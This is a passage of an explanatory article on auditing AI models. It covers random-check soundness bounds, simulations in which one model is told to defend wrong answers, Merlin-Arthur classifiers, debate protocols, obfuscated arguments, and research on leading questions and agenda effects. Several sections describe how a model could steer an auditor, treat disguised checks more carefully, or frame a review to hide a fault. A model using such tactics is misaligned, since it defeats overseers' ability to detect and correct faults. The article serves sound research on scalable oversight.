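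In most conversations the model has less control than this. The organizer asks her own questions, but she follows up on what the model has just told her, so its answers influence where she looks. She cannot know q for these follow-up questions. Zhang and colleagues propose that she fix a probability λ before each round and, with that probability, make a random check from the complete list. Otherwise she asks whatever she likes. If a random check exposes a false claim with probability at least ρ, then q = 1 − λρ, and the combined bound is 1 − cλρ. This calculation counts only the random checks, although some of her follow-up questions may be very good.

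For the 100-requirement schedule ρ is 0.01. The cost with c = 0.9 and a 5% error target is as follows:

| Chance of a random check in each round | q | Combined bound | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.991 | 332 |
| 50% | 0.995 | 0.9955 | 665 |
| 20% | 0.998 | 0.9982 | 1,663 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | No number is enough |

The number of random checks is nearly the same in every row; a fifth of 1,663, for example, is about 333. Lowering λ only adds more of the other questions between them. An auditor can therefore follow the conversation for as many questions as she likes, if she also has time to complete the random checks. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, the share of random checks had to be large enough to make honesty worthwhile, whereas here any share above zero preserves the guarantee, although a small one makes the review very long.

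The proof assumes that the model can't tell a random check from a follow-up. This matters little for a schedule, because the model can't alter the records. In an audit, though, the auditor is checking the model's own behaviour, which it can change. A question about early withdrawals in the middle of a discussion of fees might stand out, and if the model answered such questions more carefully, ρ would be lower than she thought. She could instead make the random checks in separate sessions that look like ordinary customer enquiries.

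### Simulations with a deceptive model

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with a second language model in place of the person. They used the set-up from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). One model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. In each of up to twelve rounds, the other model accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges the claim that looks weakest.

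In the deceptive runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the correct answers to 198 graduate-level science questions and instructions to defend a wrong answer to each. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that did not have these instructions, accepted the wrong answer in 12 runs (6.1%). When the prompt also stated that Sonnet's opponent was a smaller model and that Sonnet should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 wrong answers (9.1%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

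Haiku accepted honest mistakes at least as easily. When Sonnet simply tried to answer the same questions, Haiku accepted 7 of its 47 wrong first answers, or 15%. The sample is small, and the questions Sonnet gets wrong are probably also hard for Haiku to judge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25% of its right ones, so a user could not rely on its approval as a sign that an answer was right.

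None of these percentages estimates q or tests the guarantee. No human took part, and Haiku did not run prescribed checks or apply the acceptance threshold. It chose the weakest-looking claim from a list that Sonnet had written, and a skilled deceiver might be able to control which claim looks weakest. Sedoc and colleagues state that the formal guarantees do not carry over to this kind of dialogue. The simulations also tested the defence of false answers, but a model can steer an audit without giving any false answers.

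### No complete list of behaviours

These guarantees are hard to use in interpretability mainly because an auditor seldom has a complete list to draw from. The conference organizer can list all 100 requirements because the schedule determines them, but nobody can list everything a language model might do. Zhang and colleagues accept that claims about how a program behaves on every input may fall outside their framework, and "this model never gives beginners worse advice" is such a claim. If the pension auditor drew from her own list of topics, ρ would be zero for any fault outside it, and a model asked to complete the list could leave out the same topics.

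Records of real use offer a partial substitute. If the model has been on trial with customers, the auditor can draw conversations at random from the logs and test a narrower claim, such as that the model gives bad advice in fewer than 5% of conversations. With c = 0.9 and a 5% error target, 66 conversations without a fault would be enough. To test a limit of one faulty conversation in 10,000, she would need about 33,000 without a fault.

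She would also have to recognize the fault when she saw it. A recommendation of the company's own fund may look reasonable in a single conversation, and the problem may appear only when she compares the advice given to beginners with the advice given to everyone else. A check that made this comparison would work well, but she would have to suspect the problem to design it. Logs also don't cover situations that have not yet arisen, which are often what an interpreter most wants to know about.

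### Guarantees for explanations

Merlin-Arthur classifiers are designed to give a guarantee even when an interested party picks the evidence. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses three programs. Merlin selects a small part of a picture, and Arthur uses that part alone to say what kind of picture it is. The part serves as the explanation of the answer. The third program, Morgana, also selects parts but tries to make Arthur give the wrong answer. Arthur can't tell which of the two made the selection and may answer "Don't know!".

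Morgana is there to prevent a form of cheating. Suppose that pictures of boats and pictures of islands all contain both sea and sky. Merlin and Arthur could use a code in which Merlin shows a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, and every patch would come from the picture in question, but someone reading the explanations would wrongly conclude that sea is a sign of a boat. Morgana can exploit the code by showing Arthur the sky from a boat picture, which leads him to answer "island". To avoid such errors, Arthur has to stop relying on sea and sky, and Merlin then has to show something that does distinguish boats from islands.

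Completeness is how often Arthur is right when Merlin selects, and soundness is how often Arthur avoids the wrong answer when Morgana selects. Researchers can measure both on test data. Wäldchen and colleagues use them to derive a minimum for the precision of Merlin's selections, which is the chance that another picture containing the same part is of the same kind. In the simplest case, with two equally common kinds of picture and a 5% error rate on each measure, precision is at least 90%. The minimum also depends on a correlation factor, which is high when parts spread thinly across one kind of picture are concentrated in a few pictures of the other. The 90% figure assumes a factor of 1. At a factor of 10, the guarantee falls to about 60%, where chance is 50%. No current method can confirm that the factor is small for a given dataset.

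The researchers also tried to make Merlin hide discrimination. They trained the system on census data to accept only men, after removing marital status and family relationship, which Merlin could otherwise have used to signal sex. Merlin could show one fact about each person and was penalized for showing the person's sex. Without Morgana's influence, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could infer the person's sex from which fact was shown. When the researchers required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing sex. A heavier penalty made Merlin hide it again, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45% and the discrimination stopped. The guarantee therefore ensures that the evidence shown is informative, but people must still judge whether it is a proxy for something else.

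*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023) suggests that regulators could require commercial classifiers to have high completeness and soundness, and that auditors could test soundness by trying to fool Arthur themselves. This works only if the auditor's Morgana is about as capable as the company's Merlin. The original experiments used only small datasets and two classes at a time, though *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) has since extended the approach from parts of the input to concepts.

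Researchers could test auditors in a similar way. They would mix ordinary models with ones that have inserted faults, like those in *AuditBench*, and have an adversary choose the questions to get the faulty models approved. The share of faulty models that the auditors still rejected would measure the soundness of their method against this steering. The result would apply only to faults like the inserted ones, and only if the adversary steered at least as well as the models the auditors would later face.

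## Debate protocols: who chooses the next question

Random checks stop a model from choosing the auditor's questions, but they are a slow way to find a single hidden fault. Debate lets an opponent who gains by finding the fault choose the questions. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to point out what the other got wrong or left out.

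"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could feel sure of the answer after any of these statements and be wrong, so the judge doesn't decide when to stop. The debate ends when one side has no more statements that it predicts would change the judge's mind. In the pension audit, by contrast, the model could end the inquiry by saying that it had covered the main headings, because nobody present had a reason to add anything.

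### Following one line of argument

A debate follows a single line of argument and ignores the rest, which can be enough to expose a false claim. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. The judge can check whether one number is prime but has no time to check a thousand. Alice must therefore split her total, and she says that 97 of the primes are below 512 and 76 are not. If the total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong. Bob, her opponent, points to the second, which should be 75, and Alice has to split that range in the same way. After ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks it.

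If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false figure to point to. But the method depends on Bob choosing which half to examine. If Alice could choose, she would pick the lower half, where her figure is correct, and everything she said from then on could be true.

Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They proved that if the debaters had unlimited ability, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could settle a huge class of problems, including perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. They say experiments are needed to find out whether the claim holds for real judges and AI systems.

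Irving and colleagues ran an experiment in which the evidence was true but selected. Two programs with access to an image of a handwritten digit took turns revealing its pixels to a third program, the judge. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the one arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading ones. The judge had been trained on pixels picked at random, so it had not learned to allow for pixels chosen to mislead it.

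With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen in a debate, the right digit won for 88.9% of images, even though the liar argued for whichever wrong digit worked best. That figure fell to 74.4% if the liar did not have to commit to a digit at the start. Irving and colleagues compared debate with random pixels, not with six pixels chosen by the liar alone, so the result doesn't show how much harm the honest opponent prevented.

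The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the players could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit. An honest player could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke. An opponent can correct a misleading selection only if the rules allow it to show what is missing.

### What happened when people debated

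*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI tried debate with people in the second half of 2019. They settled on physics puzzles that most people find confusing. In one, judges had to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer honestly and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after ten minutes' reading. In the early free-form debates, even clever and motivated judges could not reliably find it in about an hour. The team describes what went wrong but doesn't report how often it happened.

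Dishonest debaters often avoided the weak parts of their argument. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had uneven density. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a question of their own, "can you explain why your answer is the same for A and W". This gained time and put the honest debater back on the defensive. Judges struggled to keep track of which questions were still unanswered.

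Some dishonest debaters needed few false statements. They broke the problem down in the wrong way, then filled in this framework with individually true claims. Honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate attacking the framework than when they made their own argument. An auditor faces the same difficulty if the model proposes the headings for the review. She can check every answer under "fees", "retirement" and "withdrawals" without asking whether those are the right headings.

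The team responded with stricter rules that stop a debater from escaping a question by asking another. Both debaters now write their arguments at the same time, so neither can set the framework alone. Each argument has two to four claims and at most 250 characters. Each debater then objects to parts of the other's argument, and the other concedes or contests each objection. One contested objection becomes the whole subject of the next round, a step called recursion, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

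These rules still leave open who chooses the objection to pursue. During its trials, the team made the most cautious assumption and let the dishonest debater choose. In *Debate update*, a report on their work up to late 2020, Barnes and Christiano explain that choosing between the two debaters at random also caused trouble, because whenever the dishonest debater got to choose, it could return to the same question, and the debate might never end. They therefore made debaters give up a little of their score to choose. They also added a question to every round about which answer the claims in that round support. An honest debater can pursue this question when the other side's claims are all true but misleading as a whole.

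### Questioning a copy

Ambiguous words caused another problem, which Barnes and colleagues illustrate with prime numbers. Suppose the dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater supports this with two claims:

- There are three primes up to 5.
- There are two primes between 5 and 10.

The first claim is true. The second is true if "between 5 and 10" includes 5, since 5 and 7 are both prime, but then the argument counts 5 twice. If the phrase excludes 5, the double counting disappears, but the second claim is false because 7 is the only prime left. The debater can wait to see which part the opponent attacks and then choose the meaning that protects it.

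Cross-examination prevents this. The opponent asks a copy of the debater, taken just after it made the claim, what "between" means. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued and cannot communicate with the debater, so it can't tailor its answer to the attack. In the example, the copy says that the phrase means more than 5 and up to 10, and the honest debater then attacks the second claim. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked how the two claims fit together. The opponent can also ask several copies the same question and show the judge any contradiction.

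The team could not copy people, so it had to approximate this. One suggestion was to bring in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. An AI model is easy to copy, so even without a debate, an auditor could put a question from the middle of a long conversation to a fresh copy and see whether the answer changes. This would expose a model that shifts its meaning to suit the conversation, but not the pension model, which has not raised the subject of beginners and whose copies would all tell the truth about them if asked.

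### Flaws that neither side can find

All these rules assume that the honest debater knows where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument in which neither side knows where the flaw is. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two primes. A computer can quickly establish that the number has factors without finding them, but no published method can find them in a reasonable time if the primes are large enough. A number that isn't prime has a factor no bigger than its square root, so the dishonest debater splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Both debaters know from the quick test that exactly one of these claims is false, but the honest one could tell which only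 by making progress on finding the factor.

The honest debater therefore has to guess. The dishonest one splits the chosen range again, and the honest one guesses again. After 20 splits, the chance that the remaining range contains a factor is less than one in a million. The judge almost certainly checks a small claim that is true, so the dishonest debater wins.

The judge cannot simply reject arguments whose flaws nobody can find, because an honest argument may also be long, and a dishonest opponent can always claim that it contains a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano accept that a judge could probably learn to distrust the example about factors, because searching for a factor is obviously hard. But as far as they could tell, they could construct arguments of this kind for every physics question they were studying.

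They give a recipe that works in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, a debater chooses a statement A that both sides think has a 50% chance of being true. The debater then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. Exactly one claim is therefore false, and finding it requires working out whether A is true. The debater can defend either claim by repeating the recipe with a new uncertain statement, until almost every small claim in the argument is true.

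They conclude that people can trust a large argument only if a random search would find its flaws. A random search would find them if the argument is short, or if it would take many flaws to overturn it. Whether random checks were efficient in the conference schedule depended on the same condition.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by giving up recursion. In its method, an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, but the debaters must write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. This loses much of the appeal of debate, which was to examine a small part of an argument without producing all of it.

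### Letting the prover choose

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, presented a method that keeps recursion and reverses who chooses. One system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to find a flaw and only says how likely each claim is to be true. The corrected version, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, works as follows:

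1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover gets a small payment if its answer matches a random draw made with that probability.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
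4. These imply a new probability for the claim that the prover split. If it differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points from the estimator. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 5 repeat with higher stakes.
6. At the end, a person judges the last subclaim, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the truth.

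It may seem reckless to let a possibly dishonest prover choose the subclaim, since Alice could have won the argument about primes that way. The difference is that the prover must now bet against the estimator's probabilities. Suppose that, in the last round, the estimator gives a subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover says this is too low, it gains 0.1 points if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. If subclaims of this kind really are true nine times in ten, the prover's average gain is

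0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover also gains nothing on average by saying that the probability is too high. It can choose any subclaim, but each choice is a bet at fair odds, so it can gain only where it has better information than the estimator.

In the example about factors, suppose the prover splits the possible factors into ten ranges. The estimator can assign probabilities as if exactly one range contains a factor, with each range equally likely. Each subclaim ("there is no factor in this range") then gets 90%, while the claim that the number is prime gets 0%. If the prover leads the judge to a range without a factor, the judge confirms a subclaim the estimator had already rated as likely, which does not help the claim that the number is prime. If the prover splits the chosen range into ten again, the estimator gives each smaller range a 99% chance of having no factor, so the prover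 has even less to gain.

A prover that did know where the factor was could bet safely on the other nine ranges. The proof therefore lets the estimator use the prover's own abilities, for example by running a copy of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that, for any given prover, there is an estimator that needs only limited extra computation and whose probabilities the prover cannot distinguish from the truth on average.

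But that amount grows very fast with the number of subclaims. Their bound includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. Their proof that the estimator exists also relies on a procedure nobody could run, because it requires the true answers, so developers would have to find a good estimator by training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

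### What stability costs

An estimator that can defeat obfuscated arguments can also block some honest ones. Suppose an honest prover has an argument with 100 steps, all correct and all necessary. A hostile estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being right and the conclusion no chance at all, on the grounds that exactly one step is wrong and it could be any of them. The prover can then show that the estimator was wrong by only one percentage point, whichever step it chooses.

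Honest provers can therefore be sure of winning only with stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance. The 100-step argument has ρ = 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most published studies support a drug, in a case where two thirds of them do. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of the supporting studies to eliminate the majority, so ρ is only 4.

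The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, ρᵈ is 64 for ρ = 4 and a million for ρ = 100. A prover with no stable argument loses even if it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the method cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

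This seriously restricts audits. The claim that a model gives good advice in most conversations is like the claim about the drug, but the claim that it has no hidden fault is like the 100-step argument, because one bad behaviour makes the claim false.

The July 2026 correction changed the definition of stability. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because its definition used conditional probabilities (how likely one subclaim is to be true given the others). The new definition limits only the overall chance that each subclaim is wrong and lets the errors depend on each other in any way.

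Such connections can matter a great deal. Suppose a conclusion needs at least five of nine studies to be sound, and each has a 5% chance of being unsound. If the errors are independent, the conclusion fails about once in 30,000 cases. But if the studies all rely on the same data, they may all be unsound together, and the conclusion then fails 5% of the time. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum post, describes a shared blind spot of this kind, which makes all the evidence fail together while each item still looks as reliable as before in a spot check. The failure rate would rise to 9% if the studies always failed in groups of five, which is just enough to overturn the conclusion. That is exactly the limit the corrected definition gives, with ρ = 9/5, so the new guarantee doesn't rely on independent errors.

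### How many judgements a debate needs

An opponent who can always find the flaw saves the judge a lot of work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures that work by the number of bits, or yes-or-no entries, the judge must read. Suppose Alice writes out the result of every step in a calculation with 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, and Bob names one step he says is wrong. The judge reads the 20-bit number of that step, then one bit for its result and one for each of its two inputs. The judge therefore needs to read only 23 bits, and doubling the length of the calculation adds one more.

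Twenty of those 23 bits specify where the judge should look. Without Bob, the judge would have to check nearly every step to be fairly sure of finding a single error, as with the conference schedule. The result assumes the debaters have unlimited ability, so Bob never faces an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether such small numbers are possible with realistic debaters, and whether debates between actual language models follow the same pattern.

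*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the opponent may be unable to find the flaw. The opponent again chooses the subclaim, but the choice is largely determined by a calculation. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the opponent shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

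Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and the prover says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the prover has miscounted at least 17 of its 66. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 25% chance of finding a false subclaim, without knowing anything about the papers. If the prover says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. A prover that relies on such a narrow margin loses, even if its count is correct.

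With three levels, as in the first example, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so 191 runs give at least a 95% chance. Each run needs at most one human judgement, so that takes at most 191 judgements, while checking every paper, and everything each paper rests on, would take 970,299 (99³). Unlike the prover-estimator method, this one gives a guarantee for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does.

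Li and colleagues also prove that it is close to the best possible. If a method can consult human judgement only by asking for answers, the number of judgements it needs grows at least as fast as ρᵈ. A cleverer set of rules of this type will therefore still need many judgements to verify that a model has no fault at all.

### An examination without an opponent

Zhang and colleagues point out that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in a consultancy. In a consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer and the judge may question it. In experiments where the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, judges have been less accurate in consultancies than in debates. The pension audit has no opposing debater who would gain by telling the auditor to ask about beginners.

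She could bring in an opponent, such as a copy of the model instructed to argue for rejection. If the copy had information about the fault, it would tell her to pose as a beginner and ask for a fund, so she could see the fault herself. But a copy with these instructions is not the same as a system trained to win debates, and it may not argue as hard. Also, if the original has no information about treating beginners differently, the copy has none either, and the two could debate fees and retirement without mentioning the subject.

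## Experiments on how the wording and order of questions change people's conclusions

The wording of a question matters in real conversations, but economic models of disclosure leave this out because they treat a question as a plain request for information. In agentic interpretability, the model asks questions too. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how the wording of questions affects people, starting with people who had watched films of car crashes.

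### Questions that supply part of the answer

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Each of five groups of nine read the question with a different verb. Students who read that the cars "smashed into" each other estimated 40.8 mph on average, compared with 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted".

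The verb in the question affected the students' speed estimates more than the actual speed of the cars did. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds. The average estimate was 37.7 mph for a crash at 20 mph, 36.2 for one at 30, and 39.7 and 36.1 for two at 40. The students could hardly tell the speeds apart, so they had little basis for correcting the hint in the question. An auditor is in much the same position when she judges a matter of degree, such as whether a model's advice is too cautious, with nothing to compare it to.

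Loftus and Palmer then showed another 150 students a film of a crash. They asked 50 of them the "smashed" question, 50 the "hit" question and 50 no question about speed. A week later they asked all 150 whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group not asked about speed. Higher speed estimates explain only part of the gap. Among students who had estimated the speed at 6 to 10 mph, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with 9% of the "hit" group.

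A question can also take something for granted. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, asked 75 students how fast a car was going "when it ran the stop sign" and another 75 how fast it was going "when it turned right". A few minutes later, 53% of the first group and 35% of the second said they had seen a stop sign. There was a stop sign, so the question made people more accurate, but some were probably reporting what they had picked up from the question. An auditor who did this would mistake the model's hint for her own observation and count one piece of evidence twice.

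A question that assumes something false can also change what people remember. In another of Loftus's experiments, 150 students watched a film of an accident and estimated the speed of a white sports car. For half of them, the question mentioned the car passing a barn. The film showed no barn, but a week later 17.3% of this group said they had seen one, compared with 2.7% of the others. Students who had watched eight demonstrators enter a classroom remembered an average of 8.9 if an earlier question had mentioned "twelve" and 6.4 if it had mentioned "four". A check for false answers would miss the false claim about the barn, because it appears in a question about the car's speed.

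The wording of a question can also change what people report about their own lives. Loftus describes interviews in which people who were asked whether they got headaches "frequently", and if so how often, reported an average of 2.2 a week. People who were asked the same question with "occasionally" in place of "frequently" reported an average of 0.7.

Misleading information can change how people later report an event. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect, and hundreds of studies have found it. Its size depends heavily on the material and the test, so the 15-point gap for the barn is an example rather than a typical value. The textbook chapter *Legal/Courtroom* notes that children and older adults can be more susceptible than the young adults who usually take part in these studies, and that the effect can occur even when no one intends to deceive.

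The effect on the original memory is less clear. In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza asked misled participants to choose between the true detail and a new wrong one, leaving out the one that had been suggested to them. The participants chose correctly about as often as people who had not been misled. People may therefore use a suggestion to fill a gap in memory, or simply go along with it, without forgetting what they saw.

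### The order of survey questions

Pollsters have also found that wording can have large effects. In January 2003, Pew Research Center found that 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. According to Pew's *Question order*, the position of a question can matter more than its wording.

A well-known example is a September 1997 Gallup poll that asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were each honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first, and half about Gore first. In answers to the first question, 50% said Clinton was honest and trustworthy and 68% said Gore was. In answers to the second, the figures were 57% for Clinton and 60% for Gore. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points in the first answers and 3 points in the second. David Moore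 included the poll in a 2002 review of order effects, and Wang and Busemeyer (2013) give the figures in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*.

Question order can also widen a gap. In a 1995 poll about two Republican politicians, Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, Dole led by 21 points in answers to the first question and by 31 points in answers to the second. These figures include only people who answered yes or no to both questions.

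Wang and colleagues (2014) found a regularity behind many such shifts. They analysed 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants, in which half the people answered a pair of questions in one order and half in the other. The table below illustrates the regularity using the Clinton and Gore poll. It leaves out people who didn't give a definite answer to both questions, so its percentages differ a little from those above.

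| Who is honest? | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.0% | 56.3% | +7.3 |
| Neither | 28.9% | 21.3% | −7.6 |
| Only Clinton | 4.5% | 2.6% | −1.9 |
| Only Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% | +2.2 |
| One but not the other (the two rows above added) | 22.1% | 22.5% | +0.3 |

Asking about Gore first moved people from "neither" to "both", but the share who gave the two men different answers hardly changed. For any two questions A and B, the rule is

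P(yes to A, then no to B) + P(no to A, then yes to B) = P(yes to B, then no to A) + P(no to B, then yes to A).

If one order raises the share of people who say yes only to A, it should therefore lower the share who say yes only to B by the same amount. In *Quantum Cognition*, Busemeyer and Wang (2015) report a correlation of −0.82 between these two changes across the 70 surveys, where a perfect fit would give −1.

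The researchers derived the rule from the mathematics of quantum physics, in which one measurement can change the result of the next. They do not claim that the brain is a quantum computer. Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*, replied with models that use ordinary probability.

In a simple model of this kind, suppose three in ten people just repeat their first answer and the rest judge each man separately. Repeaters never give two different answers, and the others do so equally often in either order, so the rule holds. Clinton got 53% and Gore 76% when they came first, so the model predicts 60% for Clinton and 69% for Gore when they come second. The actual figures in the poll were 59% and 67%. If this is what happened, many people changed their answer without changing their opinion. But repetition can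 only narrow the gap between the two men's ratings, so this model can't explain the poll about Gingrich and Dole.

One poll that Wang and Busemeyer examined broke the rule. Pollsters asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. When they asked about Rose first, 34% of people gave different answers for the two players, compared with 19% when they asked about Jackson first. Wang and Busemeyer had expected the rule to fail because the pollsters explained why each player was banned before asking about him, so people learned something new between their two answers. An interpreter also learns something new with every answer, so she can't use the rule to correct for the order of her questions.

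The direction of an order effect is also hard to predict. In *Question order bias revisited*, people rated a public service more highly overall if they had first rated its parts, the opposite of an earlier experiment's result. To exploit order, a model would have to predict the effect's direction, though it could learn to do this from many conversations.

Order seems to matter most when people have little else to go on. Miller and Krosnick (1998) found that the order of names on the ballot reliably affected votes in 48% of 118 Ohio election races. Candidates nearly always did better if their names came first, by an average of 2.5%, and the advantage was larger in races with little publicity. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* reports on 548 Gallup experiments that changed the order of the possible answers. People tended to favour the answer they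 heard last, especially when the question was hard to understand or came after many others. Both conditions apply when an auditor asks difficult questions late in a long session.

### Splitting one choice into several

Someone who sets the order of questions can also decide how to divide up a choice. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, describe doing this at a large flying club they belonged to. The club had one meeting to choose its aircraft, by majority vote, from a few hundred possible fleets, and members had strong and conflicting opinions. Plott and Levine, who had a chance to shape the agenda, arranged a sequence of votes that led to the fleet they wanted.

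An invented club with nine members and three possible fleets shows how this can happen:

| Number of members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All small planes | Mixed | All large planes |
| 3 | All large planes | Mixed | All small planes |
| 2 | Mixed | All large planes | All small planes |

The mixed fleet would beat all small planes by five votes to four and all large planes by six to three. But suppose the chair first asks a sensible-sounding question: should all the planes be the same size? If members vote for the side that includes their favourite, seven say yes, which eliminates the mixed fleet. Large planes then beat small ones by five to four. If the chair had first asked whether to have only large planes, six would have said no, and the mixed fleet would then have beaten the small one. In both cases, members vote honestly and receive no false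 information.

Members can defend themselves if they know the whole agenda and one another's preferences. The four who want small planes would foresee ending up with large ones, which they like least, and would vote for a mixed fleet at the start.

Plott and Levine followed this up with laboratory committees whose members earned different amounts of money depending on which option the group chose. They designed agendas to lead the groups to particular options, and most of the agendas worked. They concluded that the agenda alone could seemingly control a group's decision within a range of circumstances, though they did not know how wide that range was.

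The way a model divides a problem into questions can also change the conclusion of an auditor working alone, if she settles each question before going on to the next. Suppose the pension model has given an odd recommendation, and she thinks there is a 40% chance that its fund data are out of date, a 35% chance that it favours the company's funds and a 25% chance that it misunderstood the customer. The model might propose that they first settle whether the fault lies in the data or in its behaviour. She would pick behaviour, at 60%, and then favouritism as the more likely of the two behavioural explanations. If the model instead proposes that they first settle whether this was favouritism or an honest mistake, she would pick an honest mistake, at 65%, and then out-of-date data. If she keeps all three explanations open with their probabilities, the model's division of the problem makes no difference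 to her conclusion.

### What people infer from a demonstration

A guide's choice of what to show can also affect how long people keep looking. In 2011 Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues published experiments with preschool children and a toy that could do several things, such as squeak and light up. An adult told some children she would show them how the toy worked, then made it squeak. With others, she made it squeak as if by accident, gave the same lesson but stopped partway to attend to something else, or showed them nothing. When the children then played with the toy on their own, those who had received the full lesson tried fewer things and discovered fewer of its other functions.

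This is a reasonable inference if the teacher is knowledgeable and helpful, because she would have shown them anything else worth seeing. Suppose half of all toys have one function and half have several, and four in five teachers show everything a toy can do, while the rest show only one function. With 100 toys of each kind, teachers would show one function for all 100 single-function toys and for 20 of the others. A child who sees one function should therefore put the chance that there are no others at 100/120, or 83%. If the adult breaks off or finds the squeak by accident, the child can't draw this conclusion and has reason to keep looking.

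Agentic interpretability encourages the interpreter to see the model as a teacher. When the pension model says that they have covered the main headings, she is therefore likely to make the same inference, that the lesson is complete. She would do better to treat every such conversation as a lesson the teacher broke off, since even a cooperative model may not know what it has left out.

Children become more careful with a teacher they know has left things out. Hyowon Gweon and colleagues found in 2014 that six- and seven-year-olds who had seen a teacher leave out functions of one toy explored her next toy more. An auditor could run a similar test on a model with a fault she already knows about, to see whether its guidance leads her to that fault. A pass would not prove much, since the guidance might lead her to that fault and not to others, but a failure would be a good reason to stop following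 the model's suggestions.

### Professionals with the papers in front of them

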